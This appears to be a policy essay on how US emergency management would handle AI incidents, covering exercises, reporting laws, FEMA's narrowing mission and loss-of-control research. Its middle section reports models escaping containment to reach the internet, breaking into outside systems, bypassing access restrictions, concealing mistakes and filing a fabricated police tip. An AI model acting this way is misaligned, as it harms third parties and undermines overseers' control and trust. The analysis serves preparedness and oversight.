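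The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a simulation that another group ran on April 8, 2025. Participants first received unclear intelligence that a leading AI laboratory might have lost control of a system, then saw signs of foreign interference and weaknesses in infrastructure. One attendee, Peter Huang, concluded that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of it, and that writing one to cover every possible threat seemed impossible. That difficulty is a good argument for all-hazards planning. A short plan could set out who calls the laboratory, who checks its account and who warns the states, without predicting what the system will do.

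European officials had trouble with an earlier step, deciding whether they faced a crisis. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members in a scenario where criminals used a fictional AI model, FlowGPT, for cyberattacks. The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing. American officials would be better off here because their cyber scale already defines a significant incident.

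The European officials also had to rely on FlowGPT's developer for information about the model's risks. Their government had funded and publicly backed the company, which made it politically difficult to act against it. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model that anyone could download and run, so pressure on the first developer no longer helped much. Pressure on a developer could be similarly ineffective in the reconstruction if the agents were using a freely available model.

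The US government had run its own exercise in June 2024. CISA brought more than 50 AI experts from agencies and companies to a Microsoft building in Virginia for four hours to practice sharing information after a cyberattack on a system that used AI. Amazon's cloud division, Nvidia and OpenAI took part, as did the FBI, the NSA and the Defense Department. These are many of the people who would have to search for the agents in RAND's scenario, so practicing together was valuable. But the AI system was the target of the attack, not its source, and FEMA was not among the participants that CISA named.

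A later US Army wargame, set in 2027, brought Army officials and technology executives together to examine whether AI might help stop an attack. According to Breaking Defense, it led the Army to consider giving defensive AI agents more freedom to act without human approval during a conflict. Some of RAND's players thought that only AI could defend against AI-enabled attacks. Faster defenders would make infected networks easier to clean, but a defensive agent that wrongly disconnected a hospital could leave FEMA with another emergency. None of the organizers describes an exercise in which relief teams had to work with the people hunting an AI system.

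## The AI incidents of 2026 and how officials learned of them

In RAND's scenario, officials learn of the attack because cars crash and the power fails. The real AI incidents of 2026 did far less visible damage. The people who noticed them usually worked for the AI company, so an emergency manager would have heard of them only if the company disclosed them.

The most serious case that OpenAI has described happened in July. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that models OpenAI was testing escaped their controls, reached the internet and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models gained access to a limited amount of private data. Two milder cases, one also from July and one from September, are more useful here because their dates are clearer.

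### OpenAI's pause in September

On Sunday, September 20, OpenAI was training a research model to search for information. The model was supposed to use a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot service outside the company. The Chinese business newspaper 北京商报 (2026) reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* that OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that staff received it three minutes later.

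OpenAI stopped that training run. It then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools (IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026). ChatGPT and the company's other public services kept working. The company announced the incident on September 25, and the pause ended on October 1.

Nobody outside the company appears to have been harmed, and OpenAI considered the incident less severe than its earlier ones. It would probably have rated 0 or 1 on the government's six-level cyber scale, where a significant cyber incident starts at 3. No governor needed help, so the Stafford Act was irrelevant, and the Secretary of Homeland Security would have had no grounds for declaring a significant incident under the 2021 law.

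The incident still matters to emergency planners because one of OpenAI's main safety assumptions failed. Its safety case, the written argument that the training was safe, assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. The monitoring worked, but stopping the model may have been harder, since TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that a "kill switch" had failed. By November the company could centrally halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, and its frontier training ran with no live internet access.

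There were other gaps besides the one the model used. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company had its strongest models attack the strengthened containment, and they found ways out of protected virtual machines and new routes to the internet. It is reassuring that the company looked for these weaknesses itself, but an outside official would have had no way of knowing about them beforehand.

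OpenAI's staff knew about the incident within about 18 minutes, and the public knew after five days. Five days was reasonably quick for a harmless event, but it would have been far too slow if the model had disrupted a hospital's computers on the way. The hospital might have spent those days looking for a human attacker.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a tip about an unsolved murder to a website run by the Philadelphia police. The tip contained an invented memory of seeing someone near the scene who matched "the description."

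Anthropic had the model make up example tasks and perform them on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, told the police on October 7 and published its account on October 9.

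An AI agent sent Philadelphia police a fake tip about an unsolved homicide, but the tip went to spam and never reached homicide investigators. The police did not explain why it went to spam, so it is unclear whether the filter detected something odd or caught it by chance. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Police officials later met Anthropic's representatives, according to *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (Rosenberg, 2026).

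Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and another nine to report it, for a total delay of 81 days. A stricter reporting deadline could have shortened only the nine days. To remove most of the delay, the company would have needed to monitor what its models did on other people's websites, or the police would have needed some way to recognize an automated tip.

The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or worked around a restriction to reach data that required payment or an access token. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House, notified each agency, and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The company judged that the real-world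 impact was minimal.

None of these cases came close to a federal response threshold. The false tip probably wasn't a cyber incident under Directive 41, because the model used a public form in the ordinary way and damaged no data. Running commands on someone else's server probably qualified as one, but a single case with minimal effects would rank near the bottom of the scale.

The Philadelphia case would be harder to dismiss if the same fault had led an AI agent to send one false report to each of 1,000 county emergency centers. Each center would see a single odd message and delete it, or perhaps send a crew. Nobody would see the pattern unless the centers reported to a common office or the company noticed the fault.

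### Incidents that nobody had noticed

The Philadelphia case was not unusual. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during security tests. Two of the three affected companies did not know about the break-ins until Anthropic told them, according to Straight Arrow's *Frontier AI models escaped testing safeguards as Trump weighs regulations*. Anthropic found the incidents by searching about 141,000 records of its models' work.

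That search missed some records, and in August Anthropic found a fourth break-in, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million records. An automated first pass picked out 9.2 million for closer review by Claude, and the company found no other cases as bad as the four it already knew about. The table shows how much the time to discovery varied.

| Incident | Happened | Company found it | Company made it public |
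|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model reaches the internet | September 20 | Within 15 minutes | September 25 |
| Claude sends a false tip to police | July 18 | September 28 | October 9 |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | January | August | September 9 |

OpenAI had live monitoring during its September incident, whereas Anthropic was searching old records. Live monitoring is evidently more useful to an emergency manager than a short reporting deadline, because a deadline counted from discovery doesn't help when an incident goes undiscovered for seven months.

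OpenAI has also had long delays. On September 16 it disclosed six older incidents, the earliest from the previous October, in which models had, for example, concealed mistakes or uploaded files to public websites without permission. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published the same day, set out a voluntary procedure for future cases. The company aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, generally those involving other organizations, are handled more slowly. Emergency managers would most want to hear about these cases early, although the company could still warn an affected organization privately before publishing.

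### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires developers of the largest AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the agency that coordinates the state's response to wildfires and earthquakes and works with FEMA on federal aid.

The law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It covers four kinds of incident:

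- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior

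A "catastrophic risk" is a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

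A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. That authority can be a police force or a public safety agency and need not be Cal OES. A report must include the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description in plain language, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. It does not have to list the hospitals or utilities that use the model, which an emergency manager would want to know first.

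Cal OES reviews developers' reports and can also review reports from members of the public. It may pass developers' reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government after considering the risks to trade secrets and security, but it doesn't have to. The law doesn't let Cal OES inspect a company or order it to switch off a model. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

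The office's practice so far is hard to judge. The law exempts the reports from public records requests and does not require the first annual summary, which will contain anonymous, combined figures, until January 1, 2027. The public therefore does not yet have a count of the reports or a description of what Cal OES did with them. A county emergency manager will probably learn little from the summary, because it will omit the details that would help in preparing for a particular model's failure.

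### Whether the law would have covered these cases

The Philadelphia tip was well outside SB 53, because nobody was hurt and the model did not deceive Anthropic. The September incident at OpenAI is less clear. Nobody was hurt there either, so only the provision on deceiving the developer could apply. A lawyer for the company could argue that the model found an open route without deceiving anyone, and that the incident did not show a greater risk of catastrophe because there was an alarm within 15 minutes. A critic could reply that the provision is meant to cover a model getting around a barrier intended to contain it. The lawyer's reading is probably better, because the law specifies "deceptive techniques".

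In practice, the developer is the first to decide whether an incident must be reported. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains that the company's response teams assess, investigate and contain a possible incident, and the company works out whether any law requires a report. Its internal definition of a safety incident is deliberately broader than the legal one. The broader definition is sensible for running a company, but state officials see only the cases the company has judged reportable.

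If the September incident had been reportable, the report would have been due on October 5. OpenAI had already resumed training four days earlier.

Some much more harmful events would not be reportable. The federal cyber plan would probably miss the medical chatbot that recommends ten times the safe dose of a heart drug, and SB 53 probably would too. The chatbot's developer has not lost control of it, and bad medical advice is neither a weapon nor a crime committed by the model. The law would also not cover the failure of an AI service that thousands of hospitals use, unless one of the four kinds of incident had caused it. SB 53 is mainly about theft, misuse and loss of control, so emergency managers would still have to learn of ordinary failures from customers.

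The definition should stay narrow because if companies had to report every suspicious action, Cal OES would receive a lot of material it could not use. Reporting even one in a thousand of the records that Anthropic's first pass picked out would produce 9,200 reports. Several researchers have proposed graded thresholds for deciding which incidents should go to which officials.

### New York's law and the federal gap

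New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It resembles SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident after determining that one has occurred. The legislature's original version would have sent reports to the attorney general and the state's emergency services division. The final version sends them to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. That office may come to understand AI companies better than an emergency agency would, but someone will have to make sure that it passes on urgent reports.

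| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Cal OES; an appropriate authority if lives are at risk |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of such models | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
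| Federal cyber reporting law of 2022 | Critical infrastructure operators that suffer a serious cyber incident | 72 hours; 24 hours after paying a ransom | CISA, under its implementing rule |

The federal law puts the duty to report on the victim, which makes sense for most hacking because the hacker will not report it. It works badly when an AI developer knows about a break-in and the victim doesn't, as happened with two of the three companies in Anthropic's July disclosure. No federal law specifically requires an AI developer to report that its own model has caused harm.

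OpenAI has asked for such a law. Its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that developers should have to give prompt written notice to any organization whose security their models have circumvented, if the models then obtained, changed or destroyed protected material. Lehane also supported federal reporting of other serious incidents, though the company was still working out which ones. OpenAI has an interest in replacing fifty state rules with one national rule, but the proposal would still have helped the two companies that did not know.

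So far the federal government has relied mostly on agreement and pressure. On September 29, the heads of leading AI companies signed a document on policing themselves, which President Trump called "morally binding". After Anthropic's October report, the White House directed AI firms to secure their systems, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). The early-warning system that Emil Michael is building for the Super Intelligence Force might eventually give the government a regular source of information.

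Congress has had to ask for information about AI incidents. The Office of Rep. Casar, a House member from Texas, asked Anthropic in a letter how often its internally used models had acted outside their authorized limits in the past year, and how many of those events the company had disclosed to any government body, affected party or the public. In a follow-up, the office pressed the company on its rules for reporting incidents to the government. A federal duty to report would have made much of this correspondence unnecessary.

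### Reporting is not response

One objection to reporting laws is that they add paperwork at the worst moment and give politicians the impression that somebody has taken charge. A report does not restore power or remove an AI agent from a network. Cal OES has no authority to stop a model and may have nobody who understands one well enough to question the developer's account. In the September incident, OpenAI's engineers closed the gap without outside help, which suggests that the company will often be the only party able to act.

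This is a fair criticism of a 15-day report about an incident that has already ended. But officials cannot respond to an incident until they know about it. A hospital needs time to print medication lists, and a water company needs time to call in enough people to run its pumps by hand. An emergency manager who hears that a model is behaving dangerously can start these preparations without knowing how the model works. The companies' early notice of the cryptography weaknesses in late 2026 also let federal agencies assess the danger before the public announcement.

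The details of the report then matter less than how quickly someone receives it and what that person can do next. Oil spill reporting is a better model than SB 53's ordinary deadline. Whoever is in charge of a ship or facility must report a spill immediately to a national center that the Coast Guard staffs around the clock, and the center passes the report to the federal official who will direct the response. The first call can be incomplete because its purpose is to start the response.

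An AI developer could make a similar call within an hour of discovering that its model had entered a hospital's network, and send the full explanation later. That would have saved nine days in Philadelphia. Saving the other 72 would have taken better monitoring, which Lehane also wants the law to require.

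## FEMA's narrower mission since 2025

Reporting an AI incident quickly helps only if someone is ready to act on the report. FEMA has often coordinated the response to unusual emergencies. Since January 2025, however, the Trump administration has cut its staff, criticized its wider duties and told states to prepare to handle most disasters themselves. These steps have not changed the law, but they could reduce the help available in an AI incident because FEMA needs spare staff for work outside its disaster programs.

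### The complaint about lost focus

Four days after taking office, President Trump created the FEMA Review Council through *Executive Order 14180* (2025), which gave it up to 20 members and made the secretaries of Homeland Security and Defense its co-chairs. In the order, Trump complained that FEMA had failed disaster victims and might be politically biased. He also wrote that it had "lost mission focus" by using its staff for "missions beyond its scope and authority". As an example, he cited the more than a billion dollars FEMA had spent on migrants, though much of that money went through a shelter program that Congress had funded.

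An AI incident could easily look like another mission of this kind. The order also directed the Council to assess whether FEMA could act as a "support agency" that adds to state efforts instead of "supplanting State control of disaster relief".

The Council was supposed to report in late 2025, but Trump extended the deadline. The Congressional Research Service notes press accounts of disputes over the drafts, especially over a proposal to cut FEMA's staff by half. The public sent more than 11,700 comments, and one outside group found that most favored keeping FEMA's capacity and making reforms in good faith.

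### The order to leave all-hazards planning

On March 18, 2025, Trump ordered a review of the policies behind the whole preparedness system. The White House's *Executive Order 14239* (2025) required the national security adviser to recommend how to "shift from an all-hazards approach to a risk-informed approach" for critical infrastructure. For preparedness and response, the instruction was to "move away from an all-hazards approach", without a specified replacement.

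The response policies under review include Directives 5 and 44, which guide the choice of a federal coordinator, and the 2011 directive behind the National Preparedness Goal. The order described the Emergency Support Functions and community lifelines as part of an "overlapping and overbroad" set of functions. It gave the Secretary of Homeland Security a year to propose changes.

The order defines neither the all-hazards approach nor the risk-informed one. A risk-informed government would presumably spend most on the hazards that are most likely or would do the most damage. All-hazards planners already prioritize to some extent, since FEMA has written incident annexes for only a few hazards. The two approaches conflict only if the government lets its general capacity decline because a particular hazard ranks low.

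The order calls for a National Risk Register that quantifies "natural and malign risks" to infrastructure. The register could rank AI too low because analysts have no record of AI disasters comparable to the more than a century of storms they can use to estimate hurricane losses. It might also leave out accidental failures of AI systems, since these are neither natural nor malign.

The adviser was supposed to draw on the Council's findings for the review of response policies, which was due in mid-November 2025, but the findings did not arrive until May 2026. In mid-2026, more than a year after the order, the existing framework and Directives 5 and 44 were still in use, and responders were still working from all-hazards plans. The Council itself repeated FEMA's mission of protecting the country "from all hazards", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Disaster Policy Nerds Explain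 the Good, Bad, and Ugly*.

### What the Council proposed

The Council approved its final report on May 7, 2026. The first of its ten recommendations was to equip state, local, tribal and territorial governments to lead disaster response with federal support (NSDA's *FEMA Review Council Releases Report* (2026)). The proposals would not dismantle FEMA but could reduce the number of disasters it supports, according to PBS's *Trump-appointed FEMA review board reveals recommendations for changing the agency* (2026).

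The Council also wanted to cut the federal share of disaster costs from 75–100% to 50–75%. A state with $40 million in eligible costs would pay $10 million to $20 million, instead of at most $10 million now.

Another proposal would replace repayment for individual repairs with a single advance payment based on the hazard's characteristics and the number of people affected. The Council's example was a payment that depends on a hurricane's category. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the category measures only wind, while storm surge and rain can do much of the damage. An AI failure would be even harder to fit into such a formula, because no accepted scale converts a model's failure into dollars of public damage. The Council also proposed a single direct payment to people whose homes are uninhabitable, which would not cover people affected by an outage if their homes remained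 habitable.

Texas governor Greg Abbott, a member of the Council, argued that the changes would make FEMA more responsive and agile (Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott, FEMA Review Council Present Key Emergency Management Reform Recommendations*). Texas has frequent disasters and much experience handling them. The Council wanted to phase in its recommendations over two to three years. The Federation of American Scientists considers that timeline unrealistic, partly because some state legislatures, including Texas's, meet only every other year.

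### Hamilton takes over a smaller agency

Cameron Hamilton, who now runs FEMA, was its temporary head in 2025 when the Trump administration fired him for defending the agency. The day before, he had told a House hearing that eliminating FEMA was not in the public's interest, according to Associated Press' *Trump's pick to lead the nation's embattled disaster relief agency faces questions* (2026). Trump later nominated him to lead the agency permanently, and the Senate confirmed him on August 7, 2026. David Richardson, who had tried to eliminate FEMA while he was its acting head, said the administration had given up that goal (Hersher, *He tried to eliminate FEMA*, 2026).

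According to *FEMA overhaul now likely as agency gets new leader backed by Congress* (Frank, 2026), FEMA's staff fell by 22% between January 2025 and June 2026, to 20,300. Congress's audit agency warned that August of "critically low staffing levels", and FEMA officials told the auditors that they were working in "uncertainty and confusion". The agency had withdrawn its strategic plan in 2025 and was waiting for a confirmed administrator before writing another.

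The decline may have slowed. Craig Fugate, who ran FEMA under President Obama, told Frank that acting head Robert Fenton had been hiring again and had brought back training programs. Fugate also thought a confirmed administrator could start new programs, which an acting one could not.

### The new definition of emergency management

In late September, Hamilton issued a memorandum called *We Must Return to the Basics*. Gardner quotes the new definition from Hamilton's announcement: "the strategic coordination of emergency services" to protect lives, property and continuity of operations.

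The earlier *Principles of Emergency Management* (2007), from the International Association of Emergency Managers, defines emergency management as a managerial function that creates the framework within which communities "reduce vulnerability to hazards and cope with disasters". Under its principles, managers should consider all hazards, all phases of a disaster and everyone affected.

The new wording is narrower in two ways. It refers to emergency services where the 2007 definition referred to whole communities, and it leaves out the work of making communities less vulnerable beforehand. But it doesn't limit what can cause an emergency, so it doesn't exclude those caused by AI. "Continuity of operations" normally means keeping an organization's essential work going, which is what a 911 center would need if its AI dispatch software failed.

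The new definition is harder to apply when fire, police and ambulance crews have little to do. Helping hospitals move away from a faulty AI service, or helping agencies plan a search for copies of a runaway model, does not obviously count as coordinating emergency services. A FEMA official could cite the definition to refuse such a request, or cite continuity of operations to justify helping.

Hamilton's definition does not override the law. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Homeland Security Act still gives FEMA the mission of protecting the nation from all hazards. Federal law's own definition of emergency management covers terrorism and other man-made disasters. Directive 44 still requires FEMA to be ready to help another lead agency. The memorandum is more likely to affect what FEMA trains for, whom it hires and which extra tasks it willingly accepts.

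### Was FEMA doing too much?

FEMA made eleven non-Stafford deployments in 2022 and 2023, or about one every two months. In 2023 alone, it assisted with 84 declared emergencies and major disasters. The non-Stafford deployments were therefore a small part of its caseload, although a single one could occupy many people for months.

Supporters of a narrower mission reasonably argue that extra tasks take staff away from disasters. An employee arranging shelter for migrant children cannot also be in a town that a hurricane has just hit. The agency already had this problem during the preparations for Y2K, when FEMA's Lacy Suiter told senators that it had 31 open disasters and was "stretched kind of thin". With 5,700 fewer people, FEMA now has to commit a larger share of its staff to each extra task.

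Critics can reply that unusual emergencies also need a coordinator, and FEMA has long filled that role. President Carter refused Missouri a major disaster declaration for the 1980 heat wave but then told FEMA's director to coordinate federal help. An antipoverty agency paid for fans, air conditioners, utility bills and transport to relief centers. The explosion of TWA Flight 800 got no declaration either, but FEMA supported the federal crash investigators. With that support, they could replace several competing press conferences with twice-daily briefings for the victims' families. The families also got translators and security.

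Neither emergency fit FEMA's usual programs, and FEMA didn't need to be the leading expert on the cause of either one. The same could be true of an AI incident. If FEMA refused to help, the President would have to give the work to a department with less experience.

The critics have the stronger case on coordination, though not on every task Presidents have given FEMA. Lending 100 people, as FEMA did at the border in 2021, would take about 0.5% of its current staff, but probably a much larger share of its experienced coordinators. A small permanent team for undeclared incidents, with its own budget, would protect hurricane work better than refusing all requests for help with those incidents or improvising each time.

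### "Every state must have the appropriate financial reserves"

On October 20, 2026, Hamilton told state emergency managers in Little Rock, Arkansas, that states must build enough money and capability to handle most disasters without federal help. He argued that recovery could then begin without waiting for a presidential declaration. He hoped for fewer declarations in the future and said changes could begin "in the next six months", or by about April 2027 (Miller 2026, *FEMA chief tells states to prepare to go it alone on disasters*). The administration also plans "national mutual aid", through which states would help one another after storms, floods and fires.

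Hamilton is right that federal aid can be slow, and stronger state agencies would also help in an AI incident. For example, a state that can keep its ambulances running without their usual software does not have to wait for federal aid. State agencies already handle many incidents, most of which never receive federal support, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

But many states are not ready to take over. A FEMA report released four days before the speech found that state disaster agencies "are typically understaffed and underfunded" (Williams (2026), in *FEMA Chief Tells States*). Wyoming's emergency office gets 92% of its money from the federal government, its director told Kiowa County Press. Most states' general reserves could not replace federal disaster aid if it shrank substantially, according to The Pew Charitable Trusts (2026). Minnesota and Massachusetts have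 set up or strengthened separate disaster accounts, but these take years to fill.

Eric Holdeman, a former county emergency director, expects Presidents to ignore the new policy whenever it becomes politically inconvenient. Even if he is right, governors cannot budget for those exceptions. A Politico analysis in March, cited by Stateline, found that Trump had approved 89% of disaster requests from Republican-led states and 23% from Democratic-led ones. The office of Illinois governor JB Pritzker accused the administration of denying valid requests from Democratic states. Mears (2026), in *Reimagining Disaster Response in the Age of Chaotic Austerity*, calls the combination of less money and less predictable decisions "chaotic austerity". For an AI incident with no settled precedent, the unpredictable decisions might matter more than the reduced funding.

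### Which changes are law

The next table separates what the administration has done from what it or others have proposed.

| Step | Kind of change | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Order of January 2025 | Executive order | The Council has finished its report |
| Order of March 2025 | Presidential policy | In force, but the directives it put under review still applied in mid-2026 |
| Council's report, May 2026 | Proposals | The administration could adopt some; others need Congress |
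| New definition, September 2026 | FEMA policy | In force immediately |
| States to handle most disasters, October 2026 | Announced plan | No formal change announced at the time of the speech |
| FEMA Act of 2025 | Bill in Congress | Approved by a House committee in September 2025 |

The administration can change the criteria FEMA uses to advise the President on major disasters, but it probably needs legislation to restructure the grant programs. At least half of the Council's recommendations require congressional action, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s FEMA Council Backs Overhaul of Disaster Response* (2026). A future President could reverse the orders and the memorandum quickly, but rebuilding an experienced workforce would take much longer.

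### Why states could not manage a shared AI failure alone

Mutual aid works best when some states are unharmed. If a local failure left one state needing 200 technicians, ten others could send 20 each. If a shared AI service failed in all fifty states and each needed 200, the country would need 10,000, and moving technicians between states would not reduce the total shortage. Larger financial reserves would not help much either if every governor were trying to hire the same few specialists at once.

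States also lack authority outside their borders. Ohio's governor could order state agencies to stop using a faulty model, but could not send state police to inspect a data center in Oregon. California has more influence because many AI companies are based there, but its emergency office answers to California's governor and has no duty to set priorities for the other 49 states.

Some evidence, such as the same fault appearing at hospitals in several states, would be visible only at the national level. States could agree to share reports of such faults, but they would still need one body to receive the reports, question the developer and send everyone the same warning. States can do most of what is needed to look after their own residents, but a federal agency is much better placed to carry out these shared tasks.

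## The missing AI annex and what it would contain

FEMA reserves annexes for a "unique threat or hazard" that the general response plan does not fully cover, and no public annex addresses AI. A 2022 law ordered a catastrophe plan that could have included AI, and researchers have since proposed most of what an AI annex would need.

### The hazards that have annexes

The Federal Interagency Operational Plan had five incident annexes in March 2023, and FEMA has since issued new versions of three. The recent documents include FEMA's *Nuclear/Radiological Incident Annex to the Response and Recovery Federal Interagency Operational Plan* (2023) and *Biologically Derived Toxins Addendum* (2025), which covers poisons that living things produce. FEMA (2020) used its oil and chemical annex to withdraw an older version.

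| Incident annex | Date |
|---|---|
| Food and agriculture | In use by March 2023 |
| Biological incidents | May 2023; toxins addendum, February 2025 |
| Nuclear and radiological incidents | May 2023 |
| Power outages | January 2025 |
| Oil and chemical incidents | Replaced the version of June 2016 |

Adding AI to the list would be a fairly ordinary revision, since the list has changed before. In 2006 the *National Response Plan*, the framework's predecessor, had seven incident annexes, including ones for cyber incidents, terrorism and catastrophes in general. Those three are no longer on the list, and power outages are a new addition. FEMA has also led planning for space weather, according to Domestic Preparedness, so a hazard can get a plan before it has caused a modern American disaster.

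The public list of annexes may be incomplete, because FEMA allows some to be classified. But a classified AI annex would be of limited use, because the hospital managers, state officials and company engineers who would have to carry out much of it could not read it beforehand.

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that AI was also missing from the National Preparedness Report, FEMA's review of how ready the country is. China's national emergency plan, revised in 2025, names AI security among the risks that officials must prepare for.

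### What Congress ordered in 2022

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act became law on December 23, 2022, as part of the annual defense bill. *Title 6* of the U.S. Code defines a global catastrophic risk as the risk of events serious enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". An existential risk is one that could end in human extinction. The statute's examples are pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change, and "intentional or accidental threats" from emerging technologies.

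The act does not name AI, but its phrase about emerging technologies plainly covers it. The act also includes the word "accidental," so, unlike the law on grid emergencies, it covers a harmful AI system whether or not anybody meant harm.

Congress required the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA to assess the risks within a year and again every ten years, and to add an annex on catastrophic incidents to the federal operational plans. FEMA then had to lead a national exercise to test the annex within a year of its addition.

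The department and FEMA asked a research center that RAND runs for the government to write the assessment, and RAND (2024) examined six risks: AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, rapid climate change, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. The assessment therefore turned the law's vague category of emerging technologies into a specific official concern. It counted pandemics that begin with synthetic biology under pandemics, according to AEI, so a pathogen made with an AI model's help could fall under two of the six headings.

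RAND's assessment missed its December 2023 deadline, which did little harm. The ten-year interval between assessments is a bigger problem. It suits supervolcanoes but is much too long for AI. ChatGPT was about three weeks old when the act became law, and the next assessment is not due until December 2033.

### A plan for the effects, with nothing on the source

The U.S. Code requires the annex to include a strategy for keeping people alive by meeting basic needs, including food, water, shelter, communications, sanitation, health services and public safety. It must also cover aid from allied countries and ways to help households manage without government relief.

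Planners must assume that several kinds of infrastructure are down at once, state and local governments are barely working, and the military is fighting elsewhere or otherwise unable to help much. Those assumptions would suit a severe AI emergency better than FEMA's ordinary ones, since the usual system relies on a governor who can ask for help and on neighboring states that can send it.

The act's definition of a catastrophic incident is also broad enough to cover AI incidents. It includes any man-made disaster that causes extraordinary disruption severely affecting the population, infrastructure, environment, economy, national morale or government functions. The loss of an AI service could meet that test without causing physical damage, but it would not meet the Stafford Act's narrower definition of a major disaster.

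But the act does not require planners to work out how to stop the cause of a catastrophe. That omission hardly matters for a supervolcano, which nobody can stop, but stopping a runaway AI system would be a large part of the response. The act also gives the Secretary no new authority except to coordinate the assessments and reports, so even a perfect annex would not empower anyone to switch off a model.

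There is no public sign that FEMA has added the annex or held the exercise. The law sets no deadline for the annex, and the one-year limit on the exercise starts only when the annex is in place. The general plan of March 2023, three months after the act, listed no catastrophic annex. FEMA's similarly named *Catastrophic Incident Annex* (2008) let federal officials coordinate a response until overwhelmed local authorities could take over, but it predates the act by fourteen years.

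FEMA has held other national exercises in the meantime. Legis1, a policy news service, describes a 2024 exercise in which a hurricane in Hawaii coincided with cyberattacks in Guam. The current exercise, which began in April 2026 and will end in 2027, deals with the damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that a terrorist organization helped carry out. Participants include Colorado and the electricity industry. FEMA does not publish the results. The current scenario is close to an AI emergency. If AI agents replaced some of the terrorists' hackers, the relief work would change little, but the search for the attacker would be quite different.

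### What researchers have proposed

Wasil and colleagues worry most that the government will fail to act on a warning. An engineer at an AI company might tell a government staffer about something alarming, and the staffer might not know whom to call. Or the staffer might reach a senior official who has never heard of the danger and dismisses it.

Wasil and colleagues propose a permanent AI emergency preparedness office, modeled on the White House pandemic office that Congress created after COVID-19. Its staff would forecast dangerous capabilities, keep in touch with AI companies, write response plans and alert the President's security advisers. They also suggest regular interviews, perhaps monthly, with researchers at the three to five leading developers, and at least one hotline whose staff would recognize an AI emergency.

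The paper recommends simple plans with flowcharts, "red lines" that activate them, and telephone numbers for AI companies and the firms that supply their computing power. It cites the Department of Transportation's emergency guidebook, which tells a firefighter what to do in the first minutes after a truck spills a chemical. Simple plans of this kind are probably the paper's most useful idea, but the proposal is weak in one respect, because it does not settle where the red lines should go.

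RAND researchers found the same gap a year later. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) divided emergency response into detection, escalation and containment. It found "no clear thresholds" for when losing control of an AI system should start an emergency response. Companies had also not agreed on how to escalate a warning. The researchers recommended that governments and developers first agree on one definition of loss of control, and that developers write and practice escalation procedures.

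The definition of loss of control affects when a response plan would activate. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compares two prominent definitions. A European code of practice refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", while an international scientific report requires that there be no clear path to regaining control. A coding agent that wiped a company's database against instructions would arguably meet the European definition, but not the scientific report's, because the company easily regained control. A plan that used the European definition might activate every week, while one that used the scientific report's might activate too late.

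Stix and colleagues at the safety organization Apollo Research suggested three degrees of loss of control instead of a single threshold. "Deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is hard but possible to stop. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and ends in human extinction.

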